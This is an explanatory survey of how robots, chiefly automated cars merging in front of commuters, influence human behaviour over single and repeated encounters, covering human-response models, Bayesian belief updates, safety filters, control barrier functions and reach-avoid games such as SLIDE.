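# Keeping robots safe in the short term while limiting their long-term influence on people

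## How robots change the behaviour of people around them

Robots that move among people change what those people do. For example, a pedestrian steps aside for a delivery robot, and a driver brakes when an automated car edges over the lane marking. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this effect influence and study it using control theory and game theory. They specify the robot's goal, predict how the person will respond, and have a computer search for the robot actions that best achieve the goal given that prediction. Most of this work covers a single interaction that lasts a few seconds. A smaller and newer set of studies covers people who interact with the same robot many times and adapt to it.

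An automated car might have to change lanes at the same place every morning, in front of the same commuter, where the gap ahead of her is too short unless she slows down. The car can wait for a longer gap, or it can nudge, which means drifting toward her lane so that she sees it is about to merge and makes room. Its engineers must decide when it should do each, and their decision has effects on two very different time scales.

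### One merge and a month of merges

A robot's attempt to influence a person will probably work at first. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people drove in a simulator beside an automated car programmed to slow them down, and at first they tended to give way. Reactions within a single encounter, meaning one bounded interaction such as a merge, also seem regular enough to model. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that simulator drivers responded in significantly different ways to a car that yielded, a car that did not, and a car that adjusted to them. The short horizon is the seconds within an encounter during which the car has to predict and prevent a collision.

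The long term is the whole series of encounters in which a commuter gets to know a self-driving car. If the car yields every morning, she will probably grow bolder. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove a simulated car through 20 merges in a row against each of three controllers. Against the controller that made its intentions plain and accommodated the driver, people gained more ground as the merges went on, because they had learned that they could. There are similar anecdotes from real streets. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver named Rojas says she goes first at stop signs whenever the other car is a Waymo robotaxi, whoever has the right of way, because "that automatic car is gonna stop".

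The effect of a month of nudging is harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues expect an aggressive car to make people drive more defensively, but they warn that a car that keeps merging in front of people may make them more aggressive. In their experiment, each person met the car 36 times, and people gave way less by the end than at the beginning. Of 13 participants whose answers appear in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), five said they took the initiative around the other vehicles and seven said they became more conservative. These are self-reports from a small group, but they are a reason to doubt that nudging always makes drivers warier.

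None of these experiments lasted a month. A simulator session with twenty merges back to back cannot show whether the commuter keeps her new habit the next day or carries it over to other cars. Companies have to choose how assertively their cars drive without knowing this. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that Waymo has experimented with making its usually cautious robotaxis "confidently assertive".

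### States, actions, rewards and beliefs

Engineers must describe the encounter precisely before a computer can work on the problem. Most work on influence uses the same few terms.

The *state*, written s, is the physical situation at one moment: the position and heading of both cars. It has a robot part and a human part, s = (s_R, s_H). An *action* is what one side does at that moment. For the car, the action a_R is a steering angle and an acceleration; for the commuter, a_H is the same pair for her own vehicle. Time runs in steps, and the next state follows from the present state and both actions:

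s(t+1) = f(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t))

Here f stands for the physics of the two vehicles. The car controls one of the two actions, so it can affect where the commuter goes only by giving her a reason to act differently.

A *reward* is a number that scores a state. The car's reward r_R might increase with the distance it covers and decrease when it comes too close to the commuter, with weights that set how much each counts. The commuter has her own reward, r_H. Sagheb and colleagues assume that each side knows its own reward but not the other's. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that turns what an agent has observed so far into its next action. A crude example is "Drift left when the gap exceeds eight metres, otherwise wait." Engineers look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the sum of rewards over all time steps, averaged over the possible random outcomes.

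How many time steps is the *horizon*, H. For a single merge it may be a handful. If the two meet N times and each encounter lasts T steps, then

H = N × T

The driving study by Mun and colleagues fits the commuter's case well. It had N = 20 encounters, about a month of working mornings, and each lasted T = 75 one-second steps, for a total of H = 1,500 steps. However, their system plans only five seconds ahead, so it won't account for how today's merge affects tomorrow's unless its designers include that effect in the calculation in some other way.

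The state s leaves out the thing the car most needs to know, which is what the commuter is about to do. Her intentions are hidden, and the car has to infer them from her driving. The *robot's belief* is the probability distribution that it keeps over such hidden facts. Suppose the car starts with a 70% probability that she is driving defensively this morning and 30% that she is driving aggressively. It nudges, and she speeds up. If a defensive driver would do that one time in ten and an aggressive driver six times in ten, Bayes' rule gives

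(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28

and the probability that she is driving defensively drops from 70% to 28%. A sensible policy would now break off the merge.

Sagheb and colleagues divide the person's hidden state into two parts. The *current strategy*, z, changes quickly and includes things like whether she is driving defensively. The *adaptation state*, φ, changes slowly and describes what she has come to expect of the car and how she reacts to it. In the controller of Mun and colleagues, φ is a single number from 0, for a commuter who sees the car as assertive, to 1, for one who sees it as defensive. They call this number the human's belief, meaning her view of the car. The robot's belief is the car's estimate of her, including φ. Predicting z and φ is a separate modelling problem.

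### When each side's result depends on the other

Influence matters only when the robot and the person are interdependent. Sagheb and colleagues require that each one's reward depend on what the other does, and that the person be willing to change course in response to the robot. A car on an empty road doesn't meet these conditions, nor does a robot arm behind a locked fence. The merge does, because a collision is bad for both drivers and whether it happens depends on where both of them are.

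People adapt to a robot when their best choice depends on how it behaves. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, simulated a human-driven car and an automated one in several traffic situations, including a lane change. In the lane change, a driver facing a cautious automated car had an expected reward of 60.29 for driving cautiously and 95.28 for driving aggressively. Against an aggressive car, the rewards were nearly equal, at 40.79 for caution and 40.31 for aggression. An automated car that always gives way therefore encourages drivers to be aggressive.

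In the same simulation, this behaviour also makes driving less safe. The probability of a crash is 0.00058 per interaction when both sides are cautious and 0.00073, about a quarter higher, when one is aggressive. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model a car that always cooperates eventually ends up among drivers who never do, and so faces the higher crash risk. They assume that people exploit a cautious car only after meeting it often enough to be sure how it will behave, and that they follow their short-term reward and discount rare crashes. Drivers with a conscience or a strong fear of accidents would adapt less than the model predicts.

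### A formal definition of influence, and what it leaves out

Sagheb and colleagues turn the idea of influence into a definition that an optimiser can use. The robot has a starting policy, π_R⁰, and the person has a starting policy, π_H⁰. A new robot policy π_R′ is influential if

1. π_R′ has a higher expected total reward for the robot than π_R⁰, and
2. the person, when interacting with π_R′, follows a policy different from π_H⁰.

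Suppose the car's starting policy is to signal and take the first gap that is long enough. Four things might happen after its engineers change that policy:

| What happens | Car's reward | Commuter's behaviour | Influential by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car nudges, and she makes room | Rises | Changes | Yes |
| The car takes a faster route and never meets her | Rises | Stays the same | No |
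| The car becomes more timid, and she learns to shut it out | Falls | Changes | No |
| The car nudges and merges no faster than before, but she starts to tailgate everyone | Stays the same | Changes | No |

Sagheb and colleagues deliberately restrict the term "influence" to changes in a person's strategy that raise the robot's long-term reward. People near a robot change their behaviour in many ways, many of them trivial, and a definition that counted every change would give engineers no clear target.

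The definition excludes harm that brings the robot no reward, such as the danger to other people from the commuter who now tailgates everyone because of the car. It includes harm that does bring reward, but does not distinguish it from benefit. In the driving experiments of Sagheb and colleagues, the car's reward at each step was minus the speed of the person's vehicle, with a further 10 points off for a collision. A driver who stops dead in the road therefore earns the car a higher reward than one who keeps to a safe speed. The formula was a tool for measuring whether the car could slow people down, and nobody proposed it for real traffic, but it shows that "influential" behaviour in this sense need not be good for people. Sagheb and colleagues write that robots will affect people badly if their influence goes unregulated.

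The second condition also has to be read loosely. A policy is a rule that covers many situations, such as "make room whenever a car nudges". A commuter who has always followed that rule makes room today without changing policy, so a literal reading of the definition would exclude even the first nudge. The examples that Sagheb and colleagues give suggest that they mean a change in how the person actually drives.

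A wider definition of *influence* is more useful for questions about long-term effects. From here on, it means any change in a person's behaviour that the robot's actions cause, whether or not the robot benefits. *Unintended influence* is a lasting change that the robot causes but its designers did not ask for. Identifying either requires a *baseline*, which is how the person would have behaved without the robot's influence, and this is hard to determine on real roads.

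*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses other traffic as a baseline. Recordings made by Waymo's cars included 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of one cutting in front of another human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars. Nearly all of the difference remained among cases with similar speeds. It is hard to see how a smaller gap could earn a robotaxi any reward, so the narrow definition of influence, which counts only changes that help the robot earn reward, would miss this difference even if the cars had caused it.

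It is less certain that the Waymos caused this. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, so none shows the same driver before and after getting used to Waymos. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations: drivers may be deliberately exploiting a car that will yield, or they may have judged, correctly, that it brakes reliably. The typical gap did shrink, but the most extreme cut-ins, at under five metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). That does not fit well with the idea that drivers simply take whatever space they can get.

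### The design problem

The engineers of the merging car need a single policy that avoids hitting the commuter, gets the car into the lane, and doesn't make her a worse driver over a month of encounters. Any two of these are easier to achieve than all three. A car that always waits is safe today but may teach her to shut it out, while one that always nudges its way in gets the lane at first but may leave her frightened or eager to compete. A collision is a physical event that sensors can detect and a planner can rule out in advance, whereas the commuter's habits change slowly and out of sight, and the change may even alter what she would call a good outcome. Pandya's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, addresses safety and influence together and finds that a robot that reasons about its effect on a person can work more efficiently without giving up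 safety. However, the thesis covers only single interactions and leaves influence over repeated encounters to later work.

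## Modelling how a person responds and adapts

To decide whether to nudge, the merging car must predict how the commuter will react. Researchers have built three kinds of model for this, which differ mainly in how much change they allow. In a leader-follower model, the commuter responds to the same manoeuvre in the same way every morning. Hidden-strategy models let her way of driving change between encounters according to a fixed rule. Two-speed models also let that rule change in response to what the car does.

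### The person as a follower

A robot car and a human driver who want the same stretch of road are in effect playing a game. The car could in principle predict the driver by solving that game, which means finding a pair of plans that neither side could improve by changing only its own. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons against this. The computation is intractable. When the two sides want different things, the game has many solutions, and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind. And people don't make everyday decisions that way.

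The leader-follower model, also called a Stackelberg game, is a simplification. The car commits to a plan, and the person takes that plan as given and picks the best reply to it. Write A_R for the car's whole sequence of actions in an encounter, A_H for the commuter's, and R_R and R_H for the total rewards that result. The car then solves one optimisation inside another:

A_R* = the A_R that maximises R_R(s, A_R, g(s, A_R))

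g(s, A_R) = the A_H that maximises R_H(s, A_R, A_H)

The second line models the person, and the computer has to work it out first. For each plan the car might follow, the computer finds the commuter's best response. It then scores the plan assuming she will respond that way, and picks the plan with the highest score.

Here is the merge with two plans, two replies and invented rewards:

| Car's plan | She holds her speed | She eases off |
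|---|---|---|
| Wait for a longer gap | Car 2, commuter 5 | Car 3, commuter 3 |
| Nudge | Car −4, commuter 1 | Car 6, commuter 3 |

If the car waits, her best reply is to hold her speed, which gives her 5 rather than 3, and the car gets 2. If the car nudges, holding her speed means a near miss, so she does better to ease off, and the car gets 6. The car therefore nudges. A car that treated her as a moving obstacle, certain to hold her speed, would compare 2 for waiting with −4 for nudging, and wait.

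*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to automated driving. Until then, automated cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way, which made the cars defensive and hard to read. The car in the 2016 paper merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these moves as signals; the optimiser found them because people's responses increased the car's reward. According to Dragan, who worked on the project, the car earned significantly more reward in a driving simulator when it planned for people's responses than when it treated them as obstacles.

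The inner optimisation requires the commuter's reward function, which researchers estimate from recorded driving. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the road. People drive in a simulator, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the weights under which their driving would have been close to optimal.

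### A strategy that changes between encounters

A leader-follower planner treats its twentieth merge with the same driver exactly like the first. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An automated car is supposed to slow traffic near roadworks. The first time it brakes, the driver behind brakes too. If the driver could see no reason for it, they will probably go around the car the next time they meet.

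In their model, the person has a current strategy z, such as following the car or avoiding it. It stays the same throughout an encounter and can change before the next one:

z(i+1) ~ f(z(i), τ(i))

Here i is the encounter number, and τ(i) is the robot's record of encounter i: its states, actions and rewards. The sign ~ means the next strategy is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the last strategy and the last encounter. The rule f is the same for every encounter.

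The robot never observes z, and nobody labels the encounters "following" or "avoiding" for it. It learns z with two neural networks:

1. An *encoder* takes the record of one encounter and compresses it into a short list of numbers (eight, in this study). This list is the robot's guess at z for the next encounter.
2. A *decoder* takes that list, together with the robot's states and actions in the next encounter, and predicts what happened to the robot and what rewards it received.
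3. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions more accurate.

If a nudge on Monday usually leads to a blocked merge on Tuesday, the decoder needs information on Tuesday about whether the car nudged the day before. It can get that information only from the encoder's eight numbers, so training pushes the encoder to include it. One of the numbers may come to mean something like "she will close the gap", although nobody gave it that meaning. Training this way also limits what z can contain. If the commuter has started to tailgate other drivers on other roads, the car's own states and rewards stay the same, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent the change.

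Once the robot can predict how its actions now will affect z later, it can choose actions partly for that effect. Xie and colleagues tested this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the other arm had last blocked. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, and one trained by a standard method with no model of z stopped 44%. With the learned z, the blocker stopped 91% of the last 100 shots. It also got a bonus for blocks on the left, and it drew 41% of the striker's shots to that side by choosing where to block. A version that planned for only one shot at a time faced shots spread evenly across the left, middle and right.

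The results with people were weaker. One expert player, who aimed by the same rule as the robot striker, took 40 shots at each of two blockers. The one-shot-at-a-time version stopped 29 and the standard method stopped 18. The researchers had also hoped to test the full version on people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when a person's shot was slightly inaccurate. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can exploit a fixed rule when its opponent follows one, but it provides little evidence about whether people follow such rules.

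People respond to a robot according to different rules. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, consider a robot arm that tries to pick the same coloured block as its human partner. A cooperative partner copies the robot's last choice, a competitive one picks the block farthest from it, and an indifferent one ignores the robot. Their method adds a second hidden quantity, p, for the rule the person is using. Another encoder estimates p from the last several values of z, and another network combines p with the latest encounter to predict the next z. Both networks also output a measure of uncertainty, so the robot can hedge, for instance by reaching for the block the person has chosen most often.

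Twenty-two people tested the method by playing a computer game of tag. In each round the player hid somewhere on a circle, and a virtual robot that couldn't see them tried to reach the spot. The robot started with no experience and got no signal when a new player took over. Across 15,000 rounds it caught people 37% more often than the method of Xie and colleagues did. By the last 1,000 rounds it was also getting players to hide more often in the half of the circle nearest its starting point, where it could reach them more easily. However, the researchers had limited each move to a quarter of the circle to get more varied behaviour, because everyone in early trials had simply jumped to the point opposite the robot.

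In this model the rule can change, but the robot treats the changes as random. A car using the model could detect that the commuter has begun to react differently and adjust, but it couldn't predict that its own nudging each morning would cause the change.

### Drivers who stopped giving way

In the driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, people gave way less as they got used to a car controlled by a leader-follower planner that treated each encounter as a new game. Each of the 45 online and ten in-person participants had 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. The in-person participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far along the road they got.

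Online, people passed the car more often in their last encounters than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = 0.248). People rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so their yielding could hardly decrease. The in-person drivers got significantly farther by the end in all three settings, with the strongest result at the roundabout (t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001). This is compatible with the online result because a driver who already goes first can still learn to go faster, which choosing "pass" from a menu doesn't capture.

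So that drivers wouldn't just be getting better at the simulator during the study, the researchers had the in-person group practise on each road, with no automated car present, until they consistently reached expert-level scores. After that, they were unlikely to still be learning to steer or to take the roundabout. But they may have been learning to drive around other vehicles in general, which the practice couldn't teach. A comparison group that met a car that wasn't designed to slow them down would have helped to separate this general learning from adaptation to the controller, but everyone in the study met the same controller. The online group had no steering to learn, though they could still have been working out which choices scored well.

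The merge table shows how a planner of this kind can fail. Suppose that after two weeks the commuter has learned that the car always pulls back in time. The near miss no longer frightens her, so holding her speed against a nudge is now worth 4 to her instead of 1. She gets only 3 for easing off, so she will hold if the car nudges. The planner still uses the old figure, predicts that she will give way, and nudges. The car gets −4. Waiting would have given it 2.

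### The two-speed model

Sagheb and colleagues responded with a model in which the person's reactions can themselves shift because of the robot. It has three equations:

a_H(t) = π_H(s(t), z(t))

z(t+1) = g_s(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), z(t), φ(t))

φ(t+1) = g_l(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), φ(t))

The step t can be a moment within an encounter or a whole encounter.

The first equation gives the commuter's current action. She steers and uses the pedals based on where the two cars are and on her current strategy z. If z is "defensive" and the car drifts over the line, she brakes.

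The second function, g_s (s for short-term), gives her next driving strategy based on what has just happened and her adaptation state, φ. This state holds her current rules for reacting. A nudge makes her more defensive if her rule is to make room for merging cars, but more aggressive if she has come to see nudging as a bluff.

The third equation describes how the rules change. The function g_l, where l stands for long-term, updates φ according to how the car and the commuter have behaved. In one simulation, Sagheb and colleagues gave the driver a simple version of g_l. She starts out reacting to the car. If it has merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, she begins to move first and expects the car to react to her. After a crash, she goes back to reacting. To fit the third equation exactly, φ has to include a record of those six encounters, because g_l takes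 only the present step as input.

The car's action a_R appears in both the second and the third equations, so a single nudge may make the commuter ease off now, and it also slightly changes how she will respond to the next one. The car can measure s but has to infer z and φ, so planning with these equations is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP).

Both simpler kinds of model are special cases of this one. If φ never changes, it reduces to a hidden-strategy model. Removing φ and letting z be the car's own plan, which the person is assumed to know in advance, gives the leader-follower model.

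### Known rewards and best replies

The leader-follower car needs an accurate model of what the commuter wants. In the 45 + 10 study, its model had a good chance of being right, because participants earned points shown on the screen and the car was programmed to treat them as maximising exactly that score. The car's influence still faded, so a wrong model of their goals was probably not the main reason, although some participants may have cared more about beating the car than about points. On a real road, no score is displayed and drivers' priorities differ.

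The assumption of a best reply is also too strict. Dragan describes people who take a mug from a robot in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to change their grip to put it on a shelf. A common remedy is to assume that people are only approximately rational and choose better replies more often:

P(A_H) ∝ exp(R_H(s, A_R, A_H))

With the original figures in the merge table, easing off is worth 3 to the commuter and holding her speed is worth 1. The formula gives an 88% chance that she eases off and a 12% chance that she holds. The expected reward for nudging falls from 6 to 4.8, still well above the reward for waiting.

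The assumption that the person takes the car's plan as given is harder to fix. Dragan's car carries out only the first step of its plan, looks at what has happened, and then plans again. If a commuter holds her speed for a second, the car's new plan may be to back off. The car is supposed to be the leader, but it isn't really committed to its plan, and a driver who meets it every day has plenty of time to learn this.

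The same formula also gives the probabilities the car needs to update its belief about her by Bayes' rule. For example, the car may be unsure whether the commuter is cautious and values holding her speed against a nudge at 1, or is impatient and values it at 4. A cautious driver would hold her speed 12% of the time and an impatient one 73%, so if the commuter holds hers, the odds that she is impatient rise about sixfold.

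### Actions that reveal what a person wants

A car that never nudges a driver to see how they respond can miss evidence of what the driver wants. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that only watched the driver behind it inferred that the driver wanted to go no faster than the car's own speed, because nothing had prompted the driver to show otherwise. A car that probed could learn the driver's desired speed and then get fast drivers to move into another lane. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that a car that probes to learn someone's driving style or attentiveness does significantly better than one that only observes.

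Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for critical decision points, the situations in which a person's next action reveals most about their goal. For each goal on its list of possible goals, the robot predicts what the person would do next. It then compares the predictions for every pair of goals and adds up the differences. A high total means that different goals would lead to visibly different actions, so it's worth steering the person into that situation.

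The main test was a cooking task with 30 recipes, in which the robot and human took turns. Many recipes begin with the same steps. When the dish could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetched the remaining shared ingredients and added nothing to the bowl or the pan. The person then had to put the kale in one or the other, which revealed the dish. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average. With this method the pair needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that chose the actions it expected to be most informative and 11.0 for one that updated its beliefs without steering the person.

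Those figures come from simulated cooks who followed scripted recipes. The trials on a real robot arm were two demonstrations with one of the researchers as the cook. The method also requires a complete list of possible goals and assumes that the person doesn't change goal halfway through. That assumption is reasonable for one meal but less so for a month of commuting. Probing has another drawback in the two-speed model, because the person also learns from each probe. A car that nudges each morning to find out how the commuter will react also teaches her something about nudges.

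### Finding the actions that matter

The equations allow any robot action to affect the person, but in practice most probably do very little. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find the actions that have more effect. Six people chatted with a remotely controlled robot that occasionally rolled forward, rolled back or turned on the spot. A neural network predicted how far away the person would be a tenth of a second later, once using the robot's last two seconds of movement and once with the first 1.5 of those seconds blanked out. The researchers counted the movements in those 1.5 seconds as influential if including them made the prediction more certain, a gain measured as transfer entropy.

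People tended to step back after the robot had rolled forward and stopped, but they followed at once when it began to roll away. The robot's turns made little difference to how far away they stood.

"Influential" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. An action counts if it helps to predict what the person does, whether or not it is the cause. The operator was in a live conversation and may have moved in response to signs that the person was about to move anyway. Jiang and colleagues suggest methods better suited to causal questions as a next step. They also had only about 15 minutes of data. With a two-second window, the method can pick up immediate reactions, which belong to the short-term part of the model, but not a change in φ over many encounters.

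### Telling z and φ apart

The commuter holds her speed on a Thursday morning. She may be late for work, a change in z that will be over by Friday, or she may have learned that the car always backs off, a change in φ that will last. In the merge table, either change could raise the value of holding her speed from 1 to 4, and she would then hold it 73% of the time. The car therefore can't distinguish the two causes from her behaviour that morning.

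The car needs a series of encounters to tell whether she was in a hurry or has changed her view of it. If she doesn't give way on Thursday but does on Friday, she was probably in a hurry. If she doesn't give way any day for two weeks, she has probably changed her view of the car, unless she has a new job that starts earlier. The car also has to choose how far back to look. Parekh and Losey estimate a person's rule from a fixed number of recent encounters and assume that the rule didn't change during them. With too few encounters, the car may mistake a run of bad mornings for a lasting change, while with too many it mixes her old habits with her new ones.

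Another reason for caution is that any two-speed model can be rewritten mathematically as a hidden-strategy model with a larger z. The larger z combines the original z and φ, and the equations that update the pair never change. The study of 45 + 10 drivers shows that a car goes wrong if it is built on the assumption that drivers respond the same way every time, but a fixed rule such as "grow a little bolder whenever the car backs off" would produce the same decline in yielding. The study tested only a leader-follower car, so it can't show that modelling people requires φ.

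Keeping the two apart leaves the learning algorithm less to work out from a few dozen encounters, because the engineer has already specified that one part of the person changes quickly and another slowly. This only helps if the engineer has chosen the right slow part, and Sagheb and colleagues don't always choose the same one. In their driving examples, φ is a set of rules for reacting, while in a drone experiment it is the person's estimate of what the drone is trying to achieve. In one set of simulations, they also gave the robot the simulated person's position, which often revealed z directly. The robot still had to infer φ, but separating it from z was much easier.

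## Keeping people safe over the next few seconds

The car sometimes wrongly predicts how the commuter will respond, and during a nudge that error can cause a crash. Engineers therefore usually treat avoiding collisions separately from the car's other goals. They look for actions that keep her safe across a range of responses, including unlikely ones.

### What a safety guarantee covers

The *failure set* is the set of physical states that must never occur. For the merge, it contains every state in which the two cars touch. It can also include a safety margin. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, draw an imaginary sphere around a worker's hand and a cylinder around the last link of a robot arm, and require the two shapes to stay a minimum distance apart.

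Engineers usually treat avoiding the failure set as a constraint, which rules out any plan that violates it. A penalty would only lower the plan's score, so a large enough reward could outweigh it. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points and the reward for merging early is 3, a planner that maximises expected reward will merge early even at a collision risk of almost 3%.

A robot must check more than whether its next action causes a collision. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's basic problem as actions that break no constraint now but lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the car is closing on the commuter at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to match her speed. If the gap is only eight metres, the cars haven't touched yet, but braking won't prevent a collision unless she speeds up or gets out of the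 way. The *safe set* excludes this state because it contains only states from which the robot can still avoid failure.

Every safety guarantee covers only certain starting states, certain behaviour by the person and a certain length of time, and it may hold only with a certain probability. A car that must stay safe whatever the commuter does needs a very large gap, because she could swerve into the car on purpose. If its engineers assume that she never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, a smaller gap is enough, but the guarantee no longer holds if she brakes harder than that.

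### Filters that correct the planned action

A *safety filter* sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. The controller proposes an action, and the filter passes it on unchanged if it is safe and alters it if it isn't. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h(s), which is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

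choose the a_R closest to the planned action, such that dh/dt ≥ −α h(s)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number the engineer picks. Far from the edge, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall.

Let h be the gap to the commuter's car minus 2 metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. The filter lets the gap close at a speed of up to αh. At a gap of 12 metres, h is 10 metres, so the limit is 5 metres per second. The filter leaves a planner command to close at 3 metres per second unchanged, but reduces a command of 8 to 5. At a gap of 4 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second.

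The example assumes that the car can change its speed instantly, but a real car takes time to brake. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the basic theory and extends it to robots with limited motors and to cases where the action affects h only indirectly, as pressing an accelerator pedal does. Its applications include automotive safety systems and a robot walking across stepping stones.

The filter also needs an assumption about what the person will do, because the gap depends on both cars. A conventional barrier function uses only the present situation. With a robot arm, this can lead to large, sudden corrections when a hand moves quickly, or require a margin so wide that the robot keeps stopping unnecessarily. Busellato and colleagues added a neural network that predicts the hand's path and the uncertainty of each predicted position. The filter then adjusts the safety margin according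 to that uncertainty.

They tested this on a real six-jointed arm, both with people and with a mock hand that a second robot moved the same way each time. They report about an order of magnitude improvement over existing barrier methods, with fewer and less serious intrusions into the safety zone, though some still happened. The network's forecast is also based only on where the hand has been, so it doesn't depend on what the robot is about to do. A car with a filter like this couldn't account for the possibility that its own nudge will make the commuter slow down.

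### Reach-avoid games

A barrier filter keeps a robot out of the failure set but doesn't help it finish its task. In a *reach-avoid game*, the robot tries to finish its task by reaching a target set, such as the states in which the car is in the new lane, without ever entering the failure set. The game models the person as an opponent who tries to stop the robot.

Two *margin functions* describe the sets. The failure margin, m_fail(s), is positive inside the failure set and becomes more negative as the robot gets farther from it. The goal margin, m_goal(s), is zero or negative inside the target set and positive outside. In the version that Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, start from, a value function V combines them:

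V(s) = max{ m_fail(s), min{ m_goal(s), min over a_R of max over a_H of V(s′) } }

Here s′ is the next state, and low values are good for the robot. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. For each action the robot could take, find the reply by the person that leads to the highest V. Then pick the robot action for which this worst reply does the least damage.
2. Compare the result with m_goal(s) and keep the smaller number. A robot that is already in the target set has succeeded, whatever would have come next.
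3. Compare that with m_fail(s) and keep the larger number. If the robot is in the failure set now, no later success makes up for it.

If V(s) is zero or less, the robot can reach its target from s without a failure, whatever the person does within the limits of the model. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

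Suppose the car is four metres clear of a collision (m_fail = −4) and three metres short of its lane (m_goal = 3). A longer gap is on its way, and the commuter can't close it. The possible values of V at the next step, again invented, are:

| Car's action | She eases off | She speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the longer gap | −1 | −1 |
| Nudge | −2 | 3 |

The worst reply to waiting gives −1 and the worst reply to nudging gives 3, so the car waits. Then V = max{−4, min{3, −1}} = −1, and the merge is guaranteed.

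This reasoning makes robots overly cautious. The car waits even if 99 in 100 commuters would slow down, because the game doesn't account for how likely each response is. In heavy traffic, a longer gap may never come. If it doesn't, waiting leaves the car three metres short of its lane for as long as she refuses to make room. V is then 3, and the car has no guaranteed way to merge. In simulations by Pandya and colleagues, a robot arm that planned for the worst case kept far from every object on a table until the person's arm had moved away. People may also learn to take advantage of such a cautious robot.

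Another weakness of the standard game is that the robot learns nothing about the person during the encounter. Even after the commuter starts to brake, the car must still be prepared for her to accelerate just as hard.

### How SLIDE limits the opponent

Pandya and colleagues' method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), keeps the game but restricts what the opponent can do. It uses predictions to decide which replies the robot can rule out. In the merge table, a car that could rule out her speeding up would get −2 for nudging and −1 for waiting, so it would nudge.

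In the test task, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on a table that holds two mugs and two bottles. Each one's target is unknown to the other.

The first part of SLIDE is a neural network that predicts the person's motion given the robot's plan. It takes the last second of both arms' movement, the positions and types of the objects, and the robot's intended path for the next two seconds. It outputs a set of possible behaviours for the next second, each with a probability. If the robot plans to take a bottle, the network might give a high probability to the person reaching for a mug.

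SLIDE uses these predictions to limit the opponent. It drops any behaviour whose probability is below a threshold, then drops unlikely movements within the remaining behaviours. Among the movements left, it finds the smallest and largest forces at each joint. The opponent may use any forces within these ranges, including combinations that appear in none of the predictions. The guarantee now depends on the person's next action falling inside the ranges.

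Knowing the robot's plan narrowed the range left to the opponent. Out of a possible 20 units per joint, the average was about 12.5 with a network that didn't see the plan and about 8 with SLIDE's network, which did. The plan helped much less when the person was changing goal, which is when the robot's influence was taking effect. At those moments, the range was about 13.7 units without the plan and 12.8 with it.

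SLIDE also includes the robot's belief (the predicted behaviours and their probabilities) in the state of the game. V then depends on this belief as well as on where the arms are, so the robot's plans can account for its uncertainty shrinking or growing as it watches the person. The combined state has 39 numbers, 24 for the physical situation and 15 for the belief. A table of V with ten values for each number would need 10³⁹ entries.

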